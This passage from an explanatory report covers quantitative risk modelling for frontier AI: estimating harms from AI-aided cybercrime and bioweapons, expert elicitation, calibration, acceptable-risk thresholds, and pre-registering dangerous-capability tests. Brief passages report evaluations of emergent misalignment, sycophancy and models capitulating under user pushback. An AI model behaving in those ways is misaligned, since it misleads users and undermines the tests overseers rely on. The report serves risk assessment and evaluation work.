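The added harm from public access exceeds the benchmark in every row. Even if cybercrime cost only the $16.6 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, the same calculation would give about $2.3 billion, still above the benchmark. The result for vetted access is much less robust. If vetting let through 3% of the exposure to the two lowest tiers of criminals, instead of the assumed 0.1% to 0.5%, the added harm would be about $1.7 billion at the middle estimate.

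The researchers estimated most of the other inputs themselves, including the exposure factors. They also chose the starting figures for the ten types of attack to total $500 billion, so the split between phishing and ransomware is an assumption.

The harm calculation also changes surprisingly little with the ability it is supposed to assess. The added harm is $49.9 billion for an AI system that never completes the simulated network attack, $55.9 billion for one that completes it 2 times in 10, and $67.9 billion for one that completes it 6 times in 10. Almost three quarters of the highest figure comes from the two lowest tiers of crime, such as phishing and email fraud, where the calculation doesn't use the test result. The calculation would therefore put a system far above $1 billion whatever its score, so it can't show where on the test to place a cutoff. Anterola and colleagues accept that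 their proposed cutoff has to be justified without this calculation. They also note that the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while their estimate is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

Some other simplifications raise the estimate and others lower it. The 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes from the simulation, while multiplying estimates for each stage of such an attack gives 8.4%, about a seventh as much. The model also leaves out AI's help to defenders. But it counts only extra attacks. If AI also raised the success rate of the 50,000 existing ransomware attacks on large companies from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion.

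### Why the method gave no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues applied the same approach to biological weapons but stopped before reaching a number. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. If AI raises the chance of a workable plan from 50% to 100%, the whole attack becomes twice as likely. If it raises the chance of success at a later stage from 1% to 10%, the attack becomes ten times as likely. AI help therefore matters most at the difficult physical stages, but most tests measure knowledge.

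The structure of the chain is also uncertain. An attacker who has two independent ways to obtain a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of working, succeeds 19% of the time. A risk model that includes only one of them would understate the risk by almost half.

Researchers can check a model of cyber risk against recorded attacks and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has useful data on how often they happen, how likely they are to succeed or how much harm they do. Experts can estimate all three, but there are too few past attacks to test their estimates.

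Anterola and colleagues instead describe a trigger that developers could use once the evidence exists. It would require safeguards if at least one in ten simulations showed AI more than doubling an attacker's chance of success through gains at the physical stages. Developers would need expert estimates for each stage. They would also need a test, not yet available, that covers the whole chain, that several organisations have validated and that models have not already mastered.

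### Asking experts for numbers

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to collect expert estimates. Each expert looks at a task from a hacking test and assumes that it is the hardest one a model can solve. The expert then estimates, for example, the chance that a criminal group using this model could develop a particular kind of malware. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss and revise their answers, and the organisers combine them.

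Stating probabilities avoids the problem with Anthropic's staff survey, where one answer covered every probability up to 50%, but it takes much longer. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes one ransomware scenario with ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, and the process has at least two rounds and takes weeks or months.

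The researchers combine the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a plausible value for every quantity, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. Suppose there will be either 100 or 900 attacks, the success rate is either 1% or 9%, and each success does either $1 million or $9 million in damage, with all the values equally likely and independent. The eight combinations give:

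| Total damage | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 |
| $9 million | 3 |
| $81 million | 3 |
| $729 million | 1 |

The average is $125 million, although seven of the eight combinations give less than that. A model with these results would fail a $100 million limit on expected damage but pass a rule allowing a 15% chance of damage above $100 million. If the three quantities always rose and fell together, the average would be $365 million and the chance of exceeding $100 million would be 50%. A single expected value doesn't show how the possible outcomes are spread or how connections between the inputs affect them, so a developer should publish the whole distribution and say how it treated those connections.

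Simulation does not remove experts' biases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. Some methods reduce such biases by keeping feedback anonymous or giving more weight to experts with better records, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026).

Few people are expert in both AI and weapons or cybercrime, so Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to play five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates followed the same trend as those of one of two groups of human experts. But its estimates of how useful models with near-perfect scores on one hacking test would be to criminals were much lower than the human experts' estimates. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were keen to explore simulated experts but worried about how little evidence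 supports them. Agreement with human experts is also a weak test of simulated ones when nobody knows whether the humans are right.

### Checking probabilities against events

When events happen often enough, a *calibration plot* shows whether someone's probabilities are trustworthy. Researchers group the forecasts by stated probability and plot how often the events in each group occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, the points lie close to the diagonal. If the forecaster gives 50 events a 20% chance each, about 10 should happen. Anything from 5 to 16 would be unsurprising, so a plot based on a few dozen forecasts can reveal only large errors.

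A forecaster who always says 20% in a field where 20% of events happen is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one case from another. The Brier score rewards both calibration and *resolution*, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) defines as giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that don't. The score averages the squared gaps between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

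- Always saying 20%: 0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16
- Correctly giving half the cases 0% and the other half 40%: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.12

Both forecasters are calibrated, but only the second helps a developer decide which cases need attention.

### Estimating a harm rate without a cutoff

Calibration is much easier for everyday harms such as toxic replies, because researchers can label thousands of examples. They can then estimate a chatbot's harm rate without using a cutoff to label each reply harmful or harmless. In the method Wu and Resnick describe, people label a sample of replies, and researchers work out what share is harmful at each score and apply those shares to all the replies.

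| Grader's score | Replies | Share harmful in the labelled sample | Estimated harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Middle | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| High | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 39 |

The estimated harm rate is 3.9%. Counting only the high-scoring replies as harmful would give 2%, and counting the middle-scoring ones as well would give 10%. The labelled sample should include extra high-scoring replies, because a random sample of 100 would contain only about two.

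Using the old labels on new data requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. On platform A in the earlier example, 10% of comments scored above the cutoff. Of those, 60% were toxic, as were 3% of the rest, so 8.7% of all comments were toxic. Suppose that a year later 20% score above the cutoff. If a comment with a given score is as likely to be toxic as before, the toxic share has risen to 14.4%. If instead toxic and harmless comments each get the same mix of scores as before, the toxic share has risen to 24.2%. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone which assumption is right, so they need to label some new comments. The choice of assumption matters less when the grader is better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones.

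A company still needs a pass mark for the harm rate if it wants a verdict on the chatbot. But it no longer has to choose a second cutoff for judging individual replies, at least when reporting results.

### How well people have forecast AI

People have forecast AI test scores reasonably well but real-world effects less well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews forecasts by 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers.

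| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a hacking test | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. All three levels went up, which gives a Brier score of (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3, or 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. These results give no evidence that the group was good at forecasting such changes, though three questions are too few to show that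 it was bad at it.

These forecasts were about what OpenAI would determine, not about harm. Some forecasters thought the company had reasons to avoid reporting higher risk. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed the category from its framework. The probability that a model will "cross the threshold" can change whenever the company redefines the threshold.

Earlier forecasts were less accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Progress on some tests was so fast that the results fell at the far edge of what forecasters had thought possible. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept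 underestimating progress.

Subject expertise doesn't always make forecasts more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about AI, weapons, energy and other topics, in a tournament that began in 2022 with 169 participants. A developer choosing people to estimate risks should therefore consider their records on similar questions as well as their credentials.

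### Dangers too rare to check

Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to build a track record of predicting them. Researchers would have to observe about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, under unchanged conditions, to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is no relevant history for loss of control over AI, and warns that simplified risk scores can end discussion too early.

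The best reply is to check the parts of a risk model that cover more frequent events. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from cybercrime and losses barely change, something in the model is wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to refute.

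Checking each part of an estimate helps only up to a point, because errors in the parts multiply. If each of five stages is really twice as likely to succeed as experts think, the whole attack is 32 times as likely to succeed as they estimate. Estimates of catastrophic risk can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. They can still support a decision, but only when the estimated risk is far from the limit.

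### Confidence without numbers

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that leaving out numbers is worse than guessing them. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, but they do not speak for the whole institute. They reviewed five companies' frameworks as of March 2025. None of the frameworks gave any probabilities or stated how much risk would be acceptable after safeguards.

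Collman and colleagues mainly object that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and treat everything else as negligible. Suppose a company estimates the total risk from its listed dangers at 0.1%. If it also sees a 20% chance that it has overlooked a danger with a 1% risk, the total triples to 0.3%. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish this total, including a figure for unknown dangers, along with the chance that tests miss a dangerous ability and the chance that safeguards fail.

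One objection to stating probabilities is that a made-up number looks more scientific than it is. Companies also have a strong incentive to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues worry that a risk threshold would strengthen this incentive. They suggest using outside assessors, or having each assessor estimate only one stage of an attack so that nobody can easily aim for a particular total.

These are good reasons not to let a company's own estimate decide whether it may release a model, but not reasons to keep the estimate secret. If the company publishes a figure, critics can ask why it chose 0.1% instead of 1% and compare the figure with last year's, which they can't do with a rating of "very low" that has no strict definition. The companies have revised their frameworks since the review, but Anthropic still uses such ratings.

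### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A risk threshold is also a cutoff that someone has to choose, and industries have chosen very different ones. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British rule on transporting dangerous substances allows a yearly probability of 1 in a million, while a Swiss rule for tunnels and fixed installations allows only 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

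Limits can also reflect a special aversion to large disasters. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. The larger accident is 100 times as deadly but has to be 10,000 times as unlikely, whereas a limit based only on expected deaths would require it to be 100 times as unlikely.

The definition of a catastrophe is just as open to choice. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant put "catastrophic" economic damage at $20 billion a year and thought that damage from cyberattacks involving AI already far exceeded it. If Anterola and colleagues had used $20 billion instead of $1 billion, a developer could allow 29% of public exposure instead of 1.5%.

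The number of activities held to the same limit also matters. If ten companies each stay just below a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of catastrophe, their combined yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000. A regulator could set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies, but a company acting alone can't.

Companies that use capability thresholds still have to choose an acceptable level of risk, because every decision to release a model accepts some. Stating the level lets people debate it directly. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set it, since the public bears much of the harm. They also suggest responses milder than an automatic ban. A company that exceeds the limit could have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or run deeper tests with outside experts. A false alarm would then usually lead to a review instead of blocking a release, which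 makes these responses better suited to such uncertain estimates.

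## Fixing the rule before seeing the results

If a company tests its model before deciding how much risk is acceptable, it can always choose a limit that the model meets. Researchers in medicine and psychology guard against a similar problem with *pre-registration*. Before they know the results, they publish or file a plan that states the test, the sample size and the decision rule. AI developers could do the same with tests of dangerous capabilities.

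### A specimen rule

The table shows an invented pre-registration for a hacking test like AISI's simulated company network.

| Item | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Complete takeovers of a 32-step simulated network |
| Model version | The release candidate, retrained not to refuse and identified by a hash of its files |
| Budget | 100 million tokens per attempt, with one named scaffold |
| Trials | 50, with no early stopping |
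| Cutoff | Two or more takeovers |
| Refusals and failed runs | Rerun up to twice, then count as takeovers |
| Action if crossed | Cyber safeguards in place before release |
| Amendments | Only by the board, with a date and reasons. For 90 days the company applies the old and new rules together, and the stricter verdict counts |

The hash is a short code computed from the model's files. It changes if anyone alters them, so an auditor can confirm which version the company tested. Researchers who can reach a model only over the internet need another check. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), each answer came back with a model name, and the software stopped if that name differed from the registered one.

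Anyone can calculate the specimen rule's error rates before the test starts. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 3% chance of staying below the cutoff, and one that succeeds in 5% has a 28% chance. The single-takeover rule discussed earlier would miss fewer of these models, but it would flag 39% of models with a 1% success rate, compared with 9% under the specimen rule.

Counting unresolved attempts as takeovers puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives it a reason to fix its equipment. Under this rule, evaluators would have known in advance to repeat GPT-6 Astra's interrupted twelfth run on Zero Energy.

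### What choosing afterwards can do

Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts in the long run. Its developer runs ten attempts, hopes for a verdict of "below the line", and could defend a cutoff of two, three or four successes. By the earlier formula for repeated trials, the chance of that verdict is 15% with a cutoff of two, 38% with three and 65% with four. A developer who picks the cutoff after seeing the results gets the verdict whenever any of the three cutoffs would give it, which is 65% of the time.

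Someone who can choose among tests after seeing the results is also more likely to get the verdict they want. If each of m independent tests has a probability q of giving that verdict, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^m.

| What the developer can choose after seeing the results | Chance of "below the line" |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one test, cutoff of two) | 15% |
| The best of three similar tests, cutoff of two | 38% |
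| A cutoff of two, three or four on one test | 65% |
| Both the test and the cutoff | 96% |

The decision about when to stop testing also affects the result. Suppose the same model counts as below the cutoff if fewer than 20% of its attempts succeed. The chance of this is 8% if the developer must run 30 attempts, but 21% if the developer may also check after 10 and 20 attempts and stop as soon as the success rate is below 20%.

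Pre-registration prevents all of these choices, but it does not improve a bad cutoff. A developer that registers a cutoff of four still has a 65% chance of getting the verdict it wants. However, it has to defend the cutoff before knowing whether it needs one that lenient, and critics can calculate the 65% themselves.

### What happened in medicine and psychology

Choosing a cutoff from the data can make a test look better than it is, even when nobody intends to cheat. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, drew random samples from the records of 44,503 people who had filled in a depression questionnaire. The best cutoff for the full dataset was 8. In samples of 100 people, the apparent best cutoff ranged from 2 to 21, and using each sample's own cutoff overstated, by an average of 6.4 percentage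 points, the share of depressed people the questionnaire identified. Using 8 for every sample removed this bias.

Large trials of heart treatments found benefits far less often after registration became standard. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which had registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had registered before publication, and only 2 of them (8%) found such a benefit.

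Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If their investigators had been free to call that the main outcome, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier share. This supports the idea that registration made the difference, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove it, because reporting standards also improved and new heart drugs may have become less effective.

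The evidence from psychology is mixed. For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of Registered Reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. But *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), which left out Registered Reports, matched 193 pre-registered studies with similar unregistered ones and found no lower share of positive results among the pre-registered studies. Those studies did have larger samples and more often included an advance calculation of the sample size needed.

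The amount of detail in the plan may explain part of the difference. Brodeur and Cook, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from economics experiments. Registration alone made no meaningful difference, but studies that had also registered a complete analysis plan showed significantly less evidence of *p-hacking*, adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Careful researchers may be more likely to write complete plans, so the plans may not be the only cause of the improvement. Still, an AI company that registered only the name of its test could expect little benefit.

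Researchers also often depart from their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 psychology studies with their registered plans. Two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every change, and the other 24 made at least one change without fully disclosing it. Most changes concerned the sample size, the analysis or which data to exclude. Claesen and colleagues had already set aside seven other plans for lacking basic details, such as the planned number of participants.

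In medicine, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combines 70 reviews and estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have a main outcome that differs from the registered one. Some of those studies may have disclosed the change. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a later check of trials in digestive and liver medicine, found major differences in 76 of 285 trials. The most common was measuring the outcome at a different time.

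Giving reviewers the plan may not be enough. In one experiment, medical journals sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, but this did not reduce discrepancies. Someone probably needs to be assigned to compare the plan with the result.

### A cutoff frozen at 0.725

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) shows what a cutoff fixed in advance can reveal. Chen wanted to know whether two online services were running models from the same family. The method sends both services the same 30 texts and compares how many tokens each one counts. The score is the share of texts for which the two counts differ by the same amount.

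Chen used 12 pairs of services to choose a cutoff of 0.725, which sorted all 12 correctly. Chen then recorded a hash of the cutoff file and tested the method on 12 new pairs, but only six produced enough data. Of those six, the method correctly classified both different-family pairs but only two of the four same-family pairs.

The two missed pairs scored 0.54 and 0.43. If Chen had lowered the cutoff to 0.54 after seeing these scores, the method would have recognised three of the four pairs, and the reported detection rate would have been 75% instead of 50%. The new cutoff would also have looked reasonable, because no different-family pair in the original 12 scored above 0.53.

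Chen had also decided to exclude any pair without three usable repeats. If Chen had instead counted missing data as a mismatch, the method would have got credit for correctly rejecting four more different-family pairs that Chen hadn't been able to measure properly. A developer may be similarly tempted to record a broken dangerous-capability test as a failure by the model.

### Registering before the model exists

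A developer can secretly test a finished model and then register a rule that the model will pass. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to prevent this in research that uses language models to label data. Researchers would register their plan first, then run it on the next eligible model to be released. The paper recommends describing the eligible models precisely enough that an outsider can tell whether a new release qualifies.

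Researchers tested the idea on tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, before public language models were widely available. In the other, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the pre-registered part of the study, the same was true in 6 of 7 cases.

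The diary result is weaker than it looks. The researchers counted an effect if a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, when the true share was about 50%. With 100 pairs of diaries, a model would reach 53% by chance about 31% of the time. A chance result would therefore fail to recur about 69% of the time, close to the 73% they observed. Much of the protection against chance results may come from repeating the test, whichever model researchers use.

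A company's capability threshold has the same advantage if the company doesn't change it from one model to the next, because the company wrote it before the newer model existed. The company loses that advantage if it rewords the threshold just before a release.

### Pre-registered safety evaluations

Pre-registration is "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, according to Gringras, whose study of scaffolds is one of the exceptions. Before collecting data, Gringras decided to treat a scaffold as equivalent to no scaffold if it changed measured safety by less than 2 percentage points. Two scaffolds each lowered safety by 0.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant, but they were small enough that the scaffolds still counted as equivalent to no scaffold.

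With a margin of 1 point, neither scaffold would have qualified, because the data were compatible with drops of up to 1.2 points for one and 1.4 for the other. Registering the 2-point margin in advance stopped Gringras from choosing it to suit the results, but it doesn't show that 2 points is the right margin.

Gringras also published a list of departures from the plan, including an extra model, a different statistical method and a configuration error that halved the maximum answer length with scaffolds. A more serious problem was that the questions registered as a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, actually tested factual knowledge. Gringras added a new set in a dated addendum. A ban on amendments would have left the study without a test of sycophancy.

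*IatroBench* (2026) is a pre-registered test of whether models leave out important medical information. Its registered plan excluded empty replies and averaged the scores for each scenario, but the actual analysis used individual replies and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a harm score of 4. Under the registered rules, five of the six models showed significant harm and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). If the paper had not printed both analyses side by side, readers could not see that GPT-5.2's verdict depends on which one is used.

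Fixing the questions in advance can matter as much as fixing the cutoff. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) discusses earlier studies of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly in general. The misalignment rate was 6% on 48 pre-registered questions and 20% on other questions. If the cutoff were 10%, the result would depend on which questions were used.

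A plan can also require checking the equipment before the main test. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied how models respond when a user disputes their answers. The study first had to reproduce an earlier result, a rate of changed answers between 36% and 47%, and got 42%. A developer could similarly run an older model through a hacking test and go ahead with the main test only if the model got its usual score. This would catch a broken scaffold that makes every model look harmless.

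### If-then commitments

Company safety frameworks are a partial form of pre-registration. They contain *if-then commitments*, in which a company commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) says that both the danger level and the safeguards should be measurable, and that companies should justify each pair with a model of the risk. If the company can't achieve the required safeguards, the framework should commit it to pausing.

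The frameworks usually fix the capability threshold and the response, but they leave out much of what the specimen rule specifies between them. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement requires a fivefold acceleration for "several months", but OpenAI doesn't specify how many.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps, including pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep its promise without pausing. A company that adopted the best practices already found across the 12 frameworks would score 54%, so the low scores don't show that more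 detail is impossible.

California's SB 53 gives these promises some legal force. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, where this duty begins, the maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a vague promise is harder to break.

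### Binding rules or revisable ones

The best argument for binding rules is that the company deciding whether its AI system is dangerous profits from deciding that it isn't. The company can nearly always find a sincere reason to believe that a threshold was badly worded or that a test is no longer informative.

There is also a strong case for revising rules, because tests can become unreliable as models improve. Suppose a company had promised in 2025 to halt development if a model's 50% time horizon passed 40 hours. METR now considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody could say with confidence whether the company had to halt. Threat models can also be wrong. Barnett and Thiergart point out that companies expect warning signs to appear before dangerous abilities do, but the two could appear together. A company that discovered this would need to change its rule quickly.

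*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that strictly following a preregistered plan can lock researchers into a faulty method, and that departing from such a plan may improve their conclusions. A developer bound to a faulty registered test could release a dangerous model because it scored low on that test.

A company can bind itself to a rule for the model it is testing and still revise the rule for later ones, so these arguments conflict less than they seem to. The physics study mentioned above used a similar system. Its researchers never edited a registered file. If they found a flaw after running experiments, they created a new version with its own hash and flagged the change in any results that used the new version.

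A stricter rule can apply immediately, since a company has little to gain from inventing one, but a looser rule should wait. Many changes are stricter in some ways and looser in others, like Anthropic's new wording for novel weapons in May 2026. The specimen rule handles these by applying both the old and new versions for 90 days. It would have required Anthropic to judge Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out two weeks after the change, under both wordings.

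Companies can plan for saturation in the same way. They could adopt a rule that any score above 85% of the maximum counts as a crossing until a harder test shows otherwise. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 92% and 89% of the maximum in its two simulated influence campaigns, so under this rule Anthropic would have had to treat the result as a crossing instead of calling it inconclusive. The drawback is that some harmless models would get extra safeguards while the company built a new test.

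### Change logs and outside bodies

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate update from a retreat without a change log that gives reasons. The log should also record what the company knew when it made each change. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) sorts its analysis choices into those declared before the data existed, those declared after some other data had arrived, and those made after seeing the results. A company could label each amendment the same way and note whether staff had already tested the next model.

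A log still depends on the company's honesty about when it ran its tests, so an outside body should hold the plan. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard for reporting AI evaluations that includes whether a publicly verifiable, timestamped plan existed before the evaluation was built. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk developers submit their research plans to an authority for screening. It suggests automating the screening because existing reviews of drug trials and research on people are slow. The screening is meant to catch forbidden research, but the same authority could also hold evaluation plans.

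An outside body could also decide whether a system has crossed the cutoff. This would remove the conflict of interest, which few companies do much to control internally. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit. But the outside body would need expertise, access to unreleased models and permission to publish its evidence, which METR only partly got from Anthropic.

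An auditor needs much less access to check whether a company followed its registered plan than to decide whether a model can replace a world-leading biologist. The auditor needs the plan, the test logs and the dates, and can publish a list of departures from the plan without revealing anything about weapons or training methods. Developers could accept this check now and leave harder judgements, such as whether AI has doubled the pace of research, to bodies with deeper access.
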